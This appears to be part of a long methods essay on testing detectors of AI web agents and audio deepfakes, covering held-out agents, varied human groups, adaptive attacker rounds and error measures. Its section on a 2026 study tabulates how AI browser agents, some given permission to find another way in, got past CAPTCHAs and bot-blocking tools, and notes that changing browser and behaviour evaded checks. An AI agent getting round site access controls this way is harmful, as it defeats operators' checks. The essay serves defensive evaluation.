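A detector can lose little performance when it meets unseen agents. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a system that identifies agents from the network traffic between them and their users. Its F1 score fell only from 0.866 to 0.848 when the test included agents absent from the training data. A website cannot observe that traffic, so the result does not transfer directly to website detectors, but it is a reason to measure the loss rather than assume it will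 be large.

New ways of using a model can also defeat a detector. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested existing detectors of machine-written text on answers to three real surveys. The detectors easily caught simple uses, but their performance fell towards chance when an agent took on a respondent's full persona. Testing only on pasted chatbot answers would have missed this problem. The agents still left traces in how they behaved across a survey, and combining those cues raised the average AUC in the agent tests by 0.14 over the best existing detector.

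### Counting systems instead of sessions

Visits by the same agent are nearly copies of each other. If Skyvern always types the same way, a thousand Skyvern visits don't show how another agent types. To learn how well a detector works on agents that are new to it, testers have to treat the number of agent systems as the sample size, rather than the number of visits.

Suppose that a share p of all agent systems can get past a detector. If a tester draws n unseen systems at random, the chance that the detector catches every one is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect result, the tester can ask how large p could be before that result would take implausible luck, usually meaning a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the share missed:

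p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Unseen systems, all caught | Share of systems the detector could still miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 2015 challenge is a good check on the second row. The runner-up was nearly perfect on four unknown attacks, a result consistent with missing up to about half of all attacks, and then did badly on MaryTTS. With 16 attacks, as in ASVspoof 5, a detector with a perfect score could still miss up to one attack in six. If it missed one of the 16, that upper bound would rise to 26%.

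The difference between counting sessions and counting systems is largest in the Munich study. Choudhary and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 99.984% to 100% for their detection rate, treating every prediction as separate evidence. But all their agent sessions used the same model, browser and automation tool, so they tested only one system. Even the 95% in the first row would be generous, because that system was also in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that other models and frameworks may behave differently. They expect the signal to carry over to other tools that control the browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, but say this still needs testing.

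Repeated sessions with the same agent add some information when it gets through on some visits and not on others. Survey statisticians estimate how much with an effective sample size, N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of sessions and m is the number per agent. The correlation ρ is 0 if sessions from one agent are no more alike than sessions from different agents, and 1 if sessions from one agent always give the same result. FP-Agent has 7,000 agent sessions, 1,000 per agent. They are equivalent to about 69 independent sessions if ρ is 0.1, about 14 if it is 0.5, and seven if it is 1.

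A tester should therefore run fewer sessions on each system and test more systems. Thirty sessions are enough to judge one system. If the detector catches all thirty, the same formula gives an upper bound of 10% on its miss rate for that system. Testing 59 systems thirty times each takes 1,770 sessions, a quarter of FP-Agent's total, but supports a much stronger claim.

The calculation assumes that agents are drawn at random, but researchers pick well-known products that can finish the tasks. Many of those products share a model or a browser tool, so seven agents may amount to three or four independent cases. The bound also applies to the share of systems, not the share of visits, so a detector that misses one very popular agent could miss most of the agent traffic on a site.

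### A plan for holding agents out

Because agents share parts, a tester needs to hold them out in several ways. Each row of the table describes a separate test.

| Held out | Example | What a large loss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | Train on people and six agents, test on the seventh, then rotate | The detector relies on habits of particular products |
| All agents that control the browser in one way | Train on agents that use Playwright or the DevTools Protocol, test on agents that move the pointer through the operating system | It relies on traces of the automation tool |
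| All agents that use one company's models | Train without any agent that runs on a Claude model | It relies on how those models time and choose their actions |
| Later releases | Freeze the detector in March, test on versions released from April | It relies on details that developers have since changed |

The second test is the most likely to give a bad result. Choudhary and colleagues expect that agents acting through the operating system would evade their detector, because these agents produce the raw mouse events that Playwright leaves out. In every test, the held-out agents should run on machines that supplied no training data. Otherwise the detector may recognise the machine rather than the agent.

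The test on later releases comes closest to real use. The FP-Agent study fixed the versions of the two open-source agents but could not control updates to the others. ChatGPT Agent produced several browser fingerprints during the study, probably because OpenAI had changed something. A tester should therefore record the date and, where possible, the version of every session. A random split puts both old and new sessions in the training data, which hides the effect of such changes.

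The detector, its settings and its threshold should be final before anyone looks at the held-out results. Using those results to choose between two configurations turns the held-out agents into development data, as happened with the In-the-Wild dataset. Developers can avoid this by rotating agents through the first test while building the detector, and keeping a further group of agents untouched for a single final run.

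When a detector fails on a new agent, the next step depends on whether that agent is harder to detect or different from the agents in the training data. To find out, the tester records more sessions of the agent, retrains the detector with some of them and tests it on the rest. In the Munich study, the misses disappeared once agents were added to the training data, so almost all of the loss came from the agents being different, and the remedy was to collect examples quickly. If the error stays high after retraining, more examples will not help much, and the site needs another kind of evidence, such as a challenge.

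The published results should name every held-out system and give its number of sessions, its miss rate at the fixed threshold, and the model, browser tool and machine it used. Readers can then work out the bound themselves, counting two agents as one if they think the two have too much in common.

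## Varying the people and the conditions, not only the fakes

A tester who holds out dozens of agents but compares them all with the same few people can miss a large source of error. In the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake task, the winning team's equal error rate was 15.6%, mainly because the evaluation set contained real speech from sources that the detectors had not trained on.

### Unfamiliar real speech in 2021

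The evaluation data came from the studio collection behind the 2019 data and from the Voice Conversion Challenges of 2018 and 2020, in which research teams competed to convert voices convincingly. The rules allowed only speech from the studio collection for training. The two challenges added 26 speakers and many new fakes. Liu and colleagues recalculated the EERs using real speech or fakes from only some of these three sources.

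| Real speech from | Fakes from | Winner's EER | RawNet2 baseline's EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | All sources | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| 2018 challenge | All sources | 23.4% | 34.4% |
| 2020 challenge | All sources | 17.0% | 31.5% |
| 2019 collection | 2019 collection | 0.33% | 6.2% |
| 2019 collection | 2018 and 2020 challenges | 0.60% | 3.1% |
| 2019 collection | All sources | 0.55% | 3.6% |

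The first and last rows use the same fakes, yet the winner's EER is 15.6% in one and 0.55% in the other. The new fakes raised the winner's EER by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and they were easier for the baseline to detect than the old ones.

The 0.60% may make the winner look better than it is, though. In that row, all the real speech comes from one collection and all the fakes come from two others, so a detector that gave low scores to anything unfamiliar would do well without recognising any fakes.

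The organisers also compared the scores that the five best systems and the baseline gave speech from each source. Fakes scored about the same wherever they came from, but real speech from the 2018 and 2020 challenges scored consistently lower than real speech from the 2019 collection. Suppose familiar real speech scores around 6, unfamiliar real speech around 1 and fakes around −2. A threshold of 2 keeps out the fakes and accepts nearly all the familiar speakers, but rejects most of the unfamiliar ones. Lowering the threshold to −1 would accept most of those speakers, but also many more fakes.

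The detectors learnt from only one collection of real speech, so they probably treated the way that collection sounds, including its share of silence, as the sound of real speech in general. The detector that Lopez and colleagues tuned for In-the-Wild failed in a similar way on ASVspoof 5, where nearly all its errors were real speech labelled as fake.

### Pairing every synthesiser with every kind of real speech

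Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, propose a test that varies both sides. It has four steps:

1. Sort the fakes by synthesiser. The researchers divided eight existing collections into 164 sets, each made by one synthesiser.
2. Gather different kinds of real speech. They used nine sets: meetings recorded through headsets, meetings recorded by one distant microphone, clean audiobook readings, noisier or accented readings, news sentences, emotional speech, social media recordings and two sets of celebrity interviews.
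3. Pair each synthesiser with each kind of real speech and calculate an EER for every pair. This gives 164 × 9 = 1,476 EERs for each detector.
4. For each kind of real speech, report the average of the 164 EERs and the highest. The highest matters because an attacker can choose the synthesiser that is hardest to detect.

They report results separately for each of the nine kinds of real speech, since a newsroom checking interviews has little use for an error rate on audiobooks. Separate pairs also stop the largest set of recordings from dominating a shared threshold.

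Kwok and colleagues ran the test on three detectors built on a pre-trained speech model. The table shows the range across the three detectors for five of the nine kinds of real speech, followed by the mean over all nine.

| Real speech | Average EER | Highest EER |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 1% | 31–45% |
| Clean audiobook readings | 3–5% | 43–85% |
| Social media | 8–12% | 65–93% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 11–14% | 88–94% |
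| Celebrity interviews (first set) | 12–20% | 75–98% |
| Mean of all nine kinds | 8–11% | 64–87% |

The news sentences come from the same studio collection as the detectors' 2019 training data, which probably explains the 1%. Against the same 164 synthesisers, the average EER was at least twelve times as high when the real speech came from celebrity interviews. The researchers suggest the interviews are difficult because people in them may talk fast and in noisy public places.

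The highest EERs should be read with more caution, because the largest of 164 estimates will be partly due to chance. An EER as high as 98% also suggests that some cue misled the detector, as silence did on In-the-Wild. A tester who finds such a pair should listen to the recordings before concluding that the synthesiser is unusually good. Still, the worst case is so far from the average that publishing only the average would mislead anyone who expects a determined attacker.

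### Sixty-six languages and no real speech

The speakers' language can also differ from that of the training data. For *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) generated 2,732 hours of fake speech in 66 languages with 24 open-source synthesisers, then ran 11 public detectors on it. They class 45 of the languages as low-resource, meaning that Common Voice, a public speech collection, has less than 100 hours of scripted speech in each.

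The researchers deliberately left out real speech. It would have come from existing datasets, each with its own speakers, microphones and rooms, so a detector might have told the datasets apart instead of telling real speech from fake. A valid test would need real recordings in each language that matched the fakes in speakers, text and recording conditions.

Computing an equal error rate (EER) requires both real and fake speech, so Borodin and colleagues used a fixed threshold. For each detector, they pooled six existing datasets, found the threshold where the two error rates were equal, and applied it unchanged to every language. They measured the share of fakes the detector rejected.

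Averaged over the languages, that share ran from 27% for the weakest detector to 90% for the strongest. Individual detectors also varied widely between languages. The detector nes2net rejected 99.8% of the Chechen fakes and 0.01% of the Catalan ones. Another, aasist3, rejected nearly all the Danish fakes made with the synthesiser Piper and almost none of the Welsh fakes made with it.

Borodin and colleagues conclude that language affects detection independently of the synthesiser. But their comparison doesn't fully separate language from voice, because they used each synthesiser's default voice for each language, so the two usually changed together. Unfamiliar languages can't be the whole problem, since seven of the eleven detectors rejected fewer than 14% of the English fakes. Borodin and colleagues also report that several detectors did noticeably worse on low-resource languages, but in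 their own averages ten of the eleven did slightly better on them.

The results for the strongest detector, aasist3, show why the missing real speech matters. Its EER on the six pooled datasets was about 41%, so at the chosen threshold it wrongly rejected about 41% of the real recordings there. It may reject most unfamiliar speech, whether real or fake, and a test made up only of fakes would count that as success. Similarly, a website that tests its filter only with agents can measure how many agents the filter stops, but not how many people it turns away.

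### Telephone lines and compression

The recording or the connection can change while the speaker stays the same. In the 2021 telephone task, the organisers sent both real and fake speech through six kinds of line, so detectors could not infer the label from the line. Detectors did worse on older lines that cut off the higher frequencies of the voice than on lines that carried them. The worst results came from GSM, a heavily compressed mobile format, and from the public telephone network, where the organisers could not control or even identify the processing. Calls from France to Singapore gave about the same results as calls within one local network, so the organisers suggest using only local calls in future.

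Some fakes became much harder to detect on a bad phone line. For one voice converter, the median detection cost among the ten best systems was about 0.4 on clean speech, 0.7 over GSM and more than 0.8 over the public phone network. Averaging over attacks or lines would hide how hard this converter was to detect on those lines.

Media compression had less predictable effects in the deepfake task. Higher-quality MP3 files gave lower error rates than lower-quality ones, but quality made no such difference for M4A or Ogg files. Files compressed twice, in two different formats, were easier to classify than files compressed once as MP3 or M4A. Testers therefore can't assume that more distortion means more errors, and need to test the formats their users send.

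In ASVspoof 5, Encodec was the hardest codec, followed by the codecs that keep only the lower frequencies. Wang and colleagues report that on Encodec speech, the best entry in the closed condition had a minimum DCF of 0.35 and the second best had 0.55. In the open condition, the three best entries were all below 0.2.

On the web, the equivalent conditions include slow connections, old phones and company proxies. Delayed or lost mouse events could make a person's movements look jerky. The tester should put both people and agents through each condition, as the organisers did with real and fake speech. Otherwise the detector can use the condition itself as another shortcut for telling them apart.

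### The people who look least like the training humans

The agent studies tested a narrow group of people, and FP-Agent's participants were all students. Fayolle and colleagues served as the human baseline in their own fingerprinting study, visiting their test sites in Chrome and Firefox on two Ubuntu laptops connected to one network. All their visits got past every defence, but this is weak evidence of how the same defences treat anyone else.

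Several common ways of using a computer resemble the agent habits that these studies found. The table lists likely problems inferred from those habits.

| Visitors | What they may have in common with agents |
|---|---|
| People who navigate by keyboard | They press buttons without moving a pointer and move down the page in jumps |
| Screen-reader users | They may never touch the mouse, and the software may send the click for them |
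| People who use autofill or a password manager | Whole fields fill at once, with no keystrokes |
| Remote-desktop users | The visit may come from a data centre, and pointer movements may arrive unevenly |
| Privacy-browser users | The browser hides or alters details of the device |
| People on shared networks | Many visits come from one internet address |

Error rates for the first four groups are hard to find, so a tester should treat them as untested. Keyboard users are a particular concern because Choudhary and colleagues attribute their detector's success to missing raw mouse events, and a person using only a keyboard does not produce those either. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), a study of bots that disguise their browsers, reports that the script of DataDome, a commercial filter, also reads pointer positions and mouse clicks, while BotD, an open-source detector, does not.

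### What deployed filters do to real visitors

The same study measured how these two filters treat privacy browsers. The researchers visited a test website from a Mac, a Linux desktop, an iPad and an Android phone. DataDome labelled as bots 41% of the requests from Brave, a browser that alters some device details, and every request from Tor, a browser that hides the user's location. BotD flagged none from either, though it caught slightly fewer of the bots the researchers had paid for (47%, against DataDome's 55%).

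DataDome flagged every Brave request after roughly the first ten from each device, so a test in which each person loaded only a few pages would have missed the problem.

*FP-Inconsistent* also proposes extra rules that look for contradictions, such as a supposed iPhone with the screen size of a desktop monitor. Adding these rules to the two filters raised the share of bots caught to 77% for DataDome and 71% for BotD. The rules wrongly flagged only about 3% of 2,206 requests from students who visited the site through a private link, probably because some had changed how their browser identifies itself. But they also flagged every Tor request, because the time zone that the browser reported did not match the location of the internet address.

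The researchers argue that few people are affected, since Brave and Tor each have around 1% of the browser market or less. They also argue that sites can show flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. A site could store the result in a cookie so that people don't have to repeat the test, but people whose browsers delete cookies would have to solve a CAPTCHA repeatedly.

Shared networks affect far more people. IPv4 addresses are scarce, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one. Cloudflare explains that several people in one apartment building who visit the same site can then look like a bot. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses in Cloudflare's traffic. They found that the sites that use Cloudflare limited traffic from these addresses three times as often as traffic from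 others.

On average, Cloudflare's software labelled 7% of requests from a shared address as bot traffic, against 13.1% for other addresses. The medians were 4.8% and 4.7%, and Giotsas and Fayed conclude that the software is not biased against shared addresses. But the comparison relies on the software's own labels, so it can't show how many of the labelled requests came from real people. The rate limits are stronger evidence of harm, and they fall mostly on poorer countries. Address sharing is especially common in Africa and parts of Asia, and users usually don't know that their provider does it.

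Cloudflare reported 5.35 billion challenges a day in 2025, up from 2.14 billion in 2023. Even if only one challenge in a thousand stopped a real person, that would be more than five million wrong refusals a day.

### A sample grid for an agent detector

Cross-testing works for agents much as it does for speech. The tester records several groups of people and several agents doing the same tasks, then calculates an EER for each pairing of group and agent. The margins of the table show the false rejection rate for each group and the false acceptance rate for each agent, all at one fixed threshold. In this invented example, the detector was trained on agent A and on people who use a mouse and an ordinary browser.

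| | Agent A (known) | Agent B (new, runs in the cloud) | Agent C (new, runs in the user's browser) | False rejections at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and ordinary browser | 1% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Autofill | 2% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| Privacy browser | 5% | 9% | 17% | 15% |
| Keyboard only | 7% | 12% | 22% | 25% |
| Remote desktop | 10% | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| **False acceptances at the fixed threshold** | 1% | 5% | 20% | |

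A study with one agent and one kind of person would report the 1% in the top left corner. A study that held out agents but kept the same people would report the first row and find that the EER rises by at most five percentage points. In the first column, the agent stays the same, but the EER rises to 10% because the people change. The 15 EERs average about 10%, and the worst is 29%.

The margins give the error rate for each agent and each group of people. Because the threshold is fixed, an agent's false acceptance rate doesn't depend on which people are in the test, and a group's false rejection rate doesn't depend on which agents are. The detector accepts Agent C as human on 20% of its visits and rejects 40% of remote-desktop users.

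An overall rejection rate could hide the second problem. Suppose the site has 10,000 human visitors: 8,000 in the first group, 1,400 who use autofill, 400 with privacy browsers, 120 who use only a keyboard and 80 on remote desktops. The detector wrongly rejects 80 + 70 + 60 + 30 + 32 = 272 visitors, or 2.7%, which looks tolerable. But keyboard-only and remote-desktop users make up 2% of the visitors and 23% of those wrongly rejected.

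Recruiting in proportion to traffic would put only two keyboard users in a sample of 200 people. The tester should instead recruit a fixed number from each group and weight the results afterwards. As with agents, the sample size is the number of separate people, not the number of visits. By the formula used for unseen agents, a detector that accepts all 30 keyboard users in a test could still reject up to about 10% of keyboard users in general.

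It also helps to have some people do the tasks twice on the same computer, once with a mouse and once with only the keyboard. If the detector rejects only the keyboard sessions, the cause is how people navigate, not their equipment. To test screen-reader use, the tester needs people who rely on the software every day, since a sighted volunteer using it for the first time would behave quite differently.

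Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the real speech in training data fairly uniform, so that a detector learns the traces of fakes rather than differences between recordings, and making the evaluation data more varied. This is sensible for a speech challenge, but a website that has found a 40% false rejection rate needs to reduce it. It can add remote-desktop users to the training data, as long as it also records agents working through remote desktops. If the scores of these humans and agents still overlap after retraining, the site can offer remote-desktop users another way in, such as an emailed code, though an agent that can read its user's email could use the code too.

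## Testing against attackers who adapt

A detector can do well in a test on held-out agents and still do badly against an adaptive attacker. The developers of the held-out agents did not take the detector into account, whereas an adaptive attacker sees how it responds to each attempt and changes the next one accordingly.

Suppose a detector catches 98% of the versions of an agent that a developer might build. A developer who releases one version without checking it has a 2% chance of getting through. A developer who can test 100 versions has an 87% chance of finding one that passes, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, and can then use it for every later visit. This assumes that the versions pass or fail independently. The chance is lower when versions resemble one another, as real ones do, but attackers also improve their odds by learning from near misses instead of guessing.

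### How much the attacker knows

The evaluator decides how much the attacker can learn about the detector. The usual levels are no access, access to scores, and access to the full model. For websites, it helps to add a weaker form of score access where the attacker learns only whether a visit got through.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Guess, or practise on a stand-in detector | A bank that reveals nothing about its countermeasure |
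| Decisions only | See which attempts got through | Any website that blocks or challenges visitors |
| Scores | See whether a small change helped, even if the attempt failed | A detection service that shows scores to its customers |
| Full model | Run the detector privately, without limit | Open-source detectors such as BotD |

Kamel and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of attacks on voice systems and found that the attacks that use the most knowledge of the system are not always the most dangerous. Small alterations to a recording work well when the attacker has the full model, but often fail once a loudspeaker plays the sound across a room. Cloned voices work without any access to the model. A tester should therefore start with the level of access that the expected attackers have. Full access is still worth testing, because code can leak and the result does not depend on keeping the detector's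 workings secret.

The tester has to publish the level of attacker the test assumes next to the result, whatever that level is. Liu and colleagues point out that a security estimate is only as good as the attacker it assumes, and that most published adversarial attacks had targeted the speaker verifier, while hardly any had targeted the countermeasure.

### Attacks tuned on stand-in detectors

ASVspoof 5 was the first evaluation in the series in which any contributors of cloned voices got feedback from detectors. Those contributors tuned their voices using scores from stand-in detectors and had no access to the detectors entered in the evaluation.

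Seven of the sixteen attacks in the evaluation set were adversarial, with an alteration aimed at the countermeasure, the verifier or both. In the closed condition, alterations aimed at countermeasures substantially raised the detection cost of a typical entry in the better half. Alterations aimed at verifiers raised it less, which makes sense because this track had no verifier. They did more damage in the track that tested whole systems. But Wang and colleagues report that the winning closed entry's detection cost fell on two of the altered attacks. An alteration that misleads one detector can apparently make a fake easier for another to catch.

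Entries in the open condition, most of them built on large pre-trained speech models, did much better on every kind of attack. The gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks was also much smaller, although adversarial attacks were still harder overall.

This is encouraging, but the stand-ins were AASIST, RawNet2 and a version of LCNN, none of which used a large pre-trained model. The open result therefore shows that pre-trained detectors resist attacks tuned on other kinds of detector. Attacks tuned on a pre-trained detector might work better.

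The official baselines had the opposite problem. They were also AASIST and RawNet2, and the organisers trained the stand-ins on fakes from the same group of contributors that supplied the challenge's training data, so the attackers had in effect practised on near-copies of the baselines. Wang and colleagues suggest that the baselines' EERs of 29% and 36% may reflect lower-quality recordings and more advanced fakes, but this practice probably contributed too.

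### Simulated replay and real replay

Simulating an attacker is cheaper than recruiting one, but the simulation may be wrong. The 2021 replay task included a hidden test of this. The organisers measured the acoustics and background noise of the real rooms with the same microphones as in the main test, then used the 2019 software to compute how live and replayed speech would sound there.

Detectors did much worse on the simulated recordings than on the real ones. Four of the ten best systems had a minimum t-DCF above 0.99, and a countermeasure that ignored the sound would score 1. Liu and colleagues think the simulated recordings lacked traces of real rooms and equipment that the detectors had been using. Since these ten systems were the best on real recordings, they may also have relied on such traces more than most systems did.

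In 2019 the error had gone the other way, and countermeasures did better on simulated replays than on replays in real rooms. So a simulated attack can make a detector look better or worse than it is, and testers need some real attacks to tell which. The same applies to a program that imitates a determined bot operator by adding random pauses to a script.

For *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) played real and cloned voices through loudspeakers, a laptop, a tablet and a phone, and re-recorded the sound on phones and a pair of earbuds. The collection has 81,890 utterances from about 13,000 speakers. Its hardest test uses playback and recording devices, a room and five speech synthesisers that do not appear in the training data.

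EchoFake trained three detectors on each of three older collections: the 2019 synthetic-speech data, In-the-Wild and WaveFake. Their average EER on the hardest test was 48%, close to guessing. The paper also trained the same detectors on its own dataset.

| Detector | Trained on older data, hardest test | Trained on EchoFake, familiar conditions | Trained on EchoFake, hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
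| RawNet2 | 46–56% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| AASIST | 38–49% | 0.5% | 14.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 43–56% | 0.3% | 11.9% |

Part of the 48% comes from the labels, because a third of the fakes in the hardest test are recordings of real people replayed through a loudspeaker. The older collections contain nothing labelled as a replay, so training on them did not teach detectors to reject a replayed human voice. Even after training on EchoFake, the detectors caught only about two-thirds of the replayed real speech, compared with at least 94% of the cloned speech that had not been replayed.

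Nobody chose these replays by testing them against a detector. An attacker with a phone, a loudspeaker and no access to the detector could make them, so 48% is not a worst case.

### Six agents on nine protected websites

The 2026 study by Fayolle and colleagues is the fullest test so far of web agents against the defences that websites use. They built ten similar sites, each showing a clock, menu links in shuffled order and a freshly generated code. One site had no protection and the other nine had these defences:

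- a robots.txt file, which asks bots to stay away
- a filter on the name that the visiting software gives for itself
- reCAPTCHA v3
- the Prosopo CAPTCHA
- Anubis, a proof-of-work challenge
- Turnstile, Cloudflare's quiet check of the visitor's browser
- Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tools
- an open-source set combining robots.txt, the name filter, Prosopo and Anubis
- a Cloudflare set combining robots.txt, the name filter, Turnstile and the bot-blocking tools

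An agent passed only if it submitted a short form with the page's current code, so it could not succeed by reading a stored copy. If an agent failed with ordinary instructions, the researchers gave it permission to look for another way in. The added permission did not improve the results overall.

All six agents got past robots.txt, the name filter and Anubis. The table shows the other six defences, with a separate row for each mode or model that changed the result.

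| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Turnstile | Cloudflare blocking | Open-source set | Cloudflare set | Passed, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Claude for Chrome, Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Claude for Chrome, Opus 4.5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 7 |
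| Browser Use, local | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| Browser Use, cloud | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | With one of two models | 6 or 7 |
| Browser Use, cloud, stealth | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | 4 |
| Skyvern | No | Timed out | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 6 |
| Crawl4AI | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | 5 |
| Crawl4AI, stealth | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected" | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 6 |

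Some of these results reflect the test conditions as much as the agents. Cloudflare's blocking tools also let through cURL and wget, two simple download programs that don't imitate a browser. Fayolle and colleagues found that the tools only blocked traffic from known data centres, whereas the local tests came from a university network with a good reputation, so it was easy for an agent on a local machine to get through. Turnstile never refused ChatGPT Agent outright, but the agent failed because the page stayed stuck on the verification step.

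The researchers then asked whether they could identify visitors from technical traces alone, without using their typing or mouse movements. They trained a classifier on 80% of 1,370 visits and tested it on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits. The classifier had to name the tool behind each visit or recognise that the visitor was a person.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Internet address | 59.6% |
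| Encrypted connection (TLS) | 45.4% |
| Address and connection | 80.6% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

The address and connection identified the cloud agents but not the local ones, which shared the researchers' network and often their browser. Browser details distinguished nearly all the groups, and the main confusion was between the ordinary and stealth modes of Browser Use's cloud service. With all the evidence combined, the classifier separated all six agents from people almost perfectly. Yet several of these agents had passed all or most of the defences, so the sites were receiving usable evidence that their defences were not using.

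The evidence on human visits is much weaker. The dataset has only 40 of them, so each random split tested about eight. They came from two computers that also ran the local agents, which is good practice because it stops the classifier from relying on recognising the machine. But by the formula for unseen agents, a perfect result on two computers is compatible with misjudging up to 78% of computers in general. The random splits also put every agent in both the training and test data, so the 99.3% does not apply to new agents.

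### Will stealth tools keep backfiring?

The finding that stealth tools often made agents easier to spot comes from three modes of two products. The stealth modes of Browser Use and Crawl4AI each passed fewer defences than the product's ordinary version, while Crawl4AI's "undetected" mode passed one more defence than the ordinary version.

The two failures had different causes. About 98% of the IP addresses that Browser Use's stealth mode used belonged to data centres, compared with 2% in its ordinary cloud mode. The two modes' browser details hardly differed. Fayolle and colleagues could not tell whether the company had chosen those addresses deliberately or by mistake, but it could change them either way. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed some of the details that the browser reports about itself, and these contradicted details it had left unchanged.

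There is a good argument that contradictions will persist, because a disguise has to be consistent across the network, the browser and the visitor's behaviour, while a defender needs only one mismatch. Defenders can also add checks without announcing them. Such checks will probably keep catching neglected or carelessly built tools.

The finding is unlikely to last for well-maintained tools, because a developer who can test against a detector can find and fix the contradictions. Several of the tools changed noticeably during the four-month study. The November 2026 stress test *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* found that changing only the browser or only the behaviour left an agent detectable, but changing both got past every check tested. The timing between actions remained a possible signal.

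Cost may slow this down. Fayolle and colleagues point out that web agents cost more to run than simple scrapers, which for now limits large-scale use to people with money. The researchers expect this cost gap to narrow.

An off-the-shelf stealth tool counts as another held-out agent. It becomes an adaptive attack only when someone adjusts it in response to the detector under test. A graded series of disguises fixed in advance, like the five levels in the Munich study, is not adaptive either.

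### A protocol for an adaptive round

The tester needs a private copy of the website, a frozen detector and at least two attacking teams that did not build the detector. The tester keeps the detector's threshold fixed and measures how many people it rejects at that threshold. Otherwise, a detector could score well by rejecting almost everyone. The agent must also finish the task, as in the honeypot study, because an agent that loads a page and does nothing may go undetected.

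In the first round, the teams learn only what any visitor would, which is whether the site let them in, challenged them or blocked them. In a separate round, new teams get the detector's scores or the full model. The difference in results between the rounds shows how much the detector depends on secrecy.

An attacker with visitor-level access should get as many attempts as the live site would allow, with every visit to the copied site counted as an attempt. If the live site suspends an account after 20 blocked visits and an attacker could plausibly open 50 accounts, the limit is 1,000 attempts. The tester should also record results at earlier points, such as 10 and 100 attempts, because a detector that fails after 10 attempts is much worse than one that fails after 1,000.

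**Budget.** The tester decides how many people attack the detector, how long they work and how much they can spend on models and computing. The total cost should roughly match what a successful attacker could earn. A survey that pays out $2,000 in total is unlikely to attract a $20,000 attack, unless the same agent could also be used on many other surveys.

A round ends when the attempts, time or money run out, or when a team decides its agent is ready. The tester writes this rule down beforehand so that nobody can stop the round when the results suit them. When the round ends, each team submits one agent, and the tester runs it on at least 100 fresh visits, using accounts and machines that the team did not use for tuning.

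The fresh visits matter because a team picks the version that did best, and some of that success is luck. Suppose a team tries 50 versions ten times each, and each has a true pass rate of 20%. The chance that at least one passes five or more times, and so looks far better than it is, is 81%. ASVspoof 5 handled the same problem among detector builders by allowing four submissions a day during practice and only one in the final evaluation.

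**What to publish.** The main result should be a set of rates, as in this invented example:

| Round | Attempts used | Agent visits that passed | People rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agents | 0 | 5% | 2% |
| Decisions only | 100 | 9% | 2% |
| Decisions only | 1,000 | 24% | 2% |
| Full model | 1,000 | 61% | 2% |

The seller of this detector could truthfully advertise that it catches 95% of agents, but that figure covers only agents whose operators are not trying to evade it. The test report should give the versions of the detector and agents, the budget each attacking team spent, and the results of teams that failed. If every team fails, the tester can claim only that the detector withstood those teams with those budgets.

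The tester can publish the general kind of change that evaded the detector, such as changes to the browser or to behaviour, and send the details privately to the detector's makers. This makes the result harder for other researchers to reproduce, but publishing working code would give it to the people the detector is meant to stop.

The makers can then retrain the detector on the recorded visits and face a new team of attackers. Before the new team starts, the tester should measure false rejections again for each group of people, including those who use only a keyboard or a remote desktop, because the retrained detector may catch better-disguised agents by also rejecting more of the people who resemble them.

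## Choosing the error measure and fixing the threshold

In the adaptive test, attackers try to get past a detector whose threshold is fixed beforehand. The best threshold depends on how common agents are and how serious each kind of error is. The equal error rate (EER) reflects neither, and ASVspoof eventually stopped ranking detectors by it.

### A 3% error rate on a million visits

Suppose a website receives a million visits a month and AI agents make 1% of them. The site's detector has an EER of 3%, close to the best results in ASVspoof 5. The site uses the threshold at which both error rates are 3%.

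| Visitors | Visits | Flagged as agents | Treated as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 |
| People | 990,000 | 29,700 | 960,300 |

The detector catches 9,700 agents and flags 29,700 people, so three out of four flagged visitors are human. Counting the 300 agents it misses, it makes 30,000 errors. Without a detector, the site would let in all 10,000 agents and make a third as many errors.

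When people outnumber agents by 99 to 1, a detector that wrongly flags 3% of people and catches 97% of agents makes more errors than having no detector, because it flags far more people than agents. If agents made half of the visits in a sample of one million, the same detector would make 30,000 errors, compared with 500,000 without it.

Counting errors gives every error the same weight. If letting an agent in harms the site more than about three times as much as flagging a person, the detector is worth running even at this threshold, because it stops 9,700 agents while flagging 29,700 people.

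### Why ASVspoof demoted the EER

According to *t-DCF* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2018), the organisers used the EER in the first two challenges to keep them simple and attract researchers from outside speaker recognition. By 2018 they wanted to replace it, partly because its threshold is poorly suited to telephone banking, where nearly all callers are real customers and attacks are rare.

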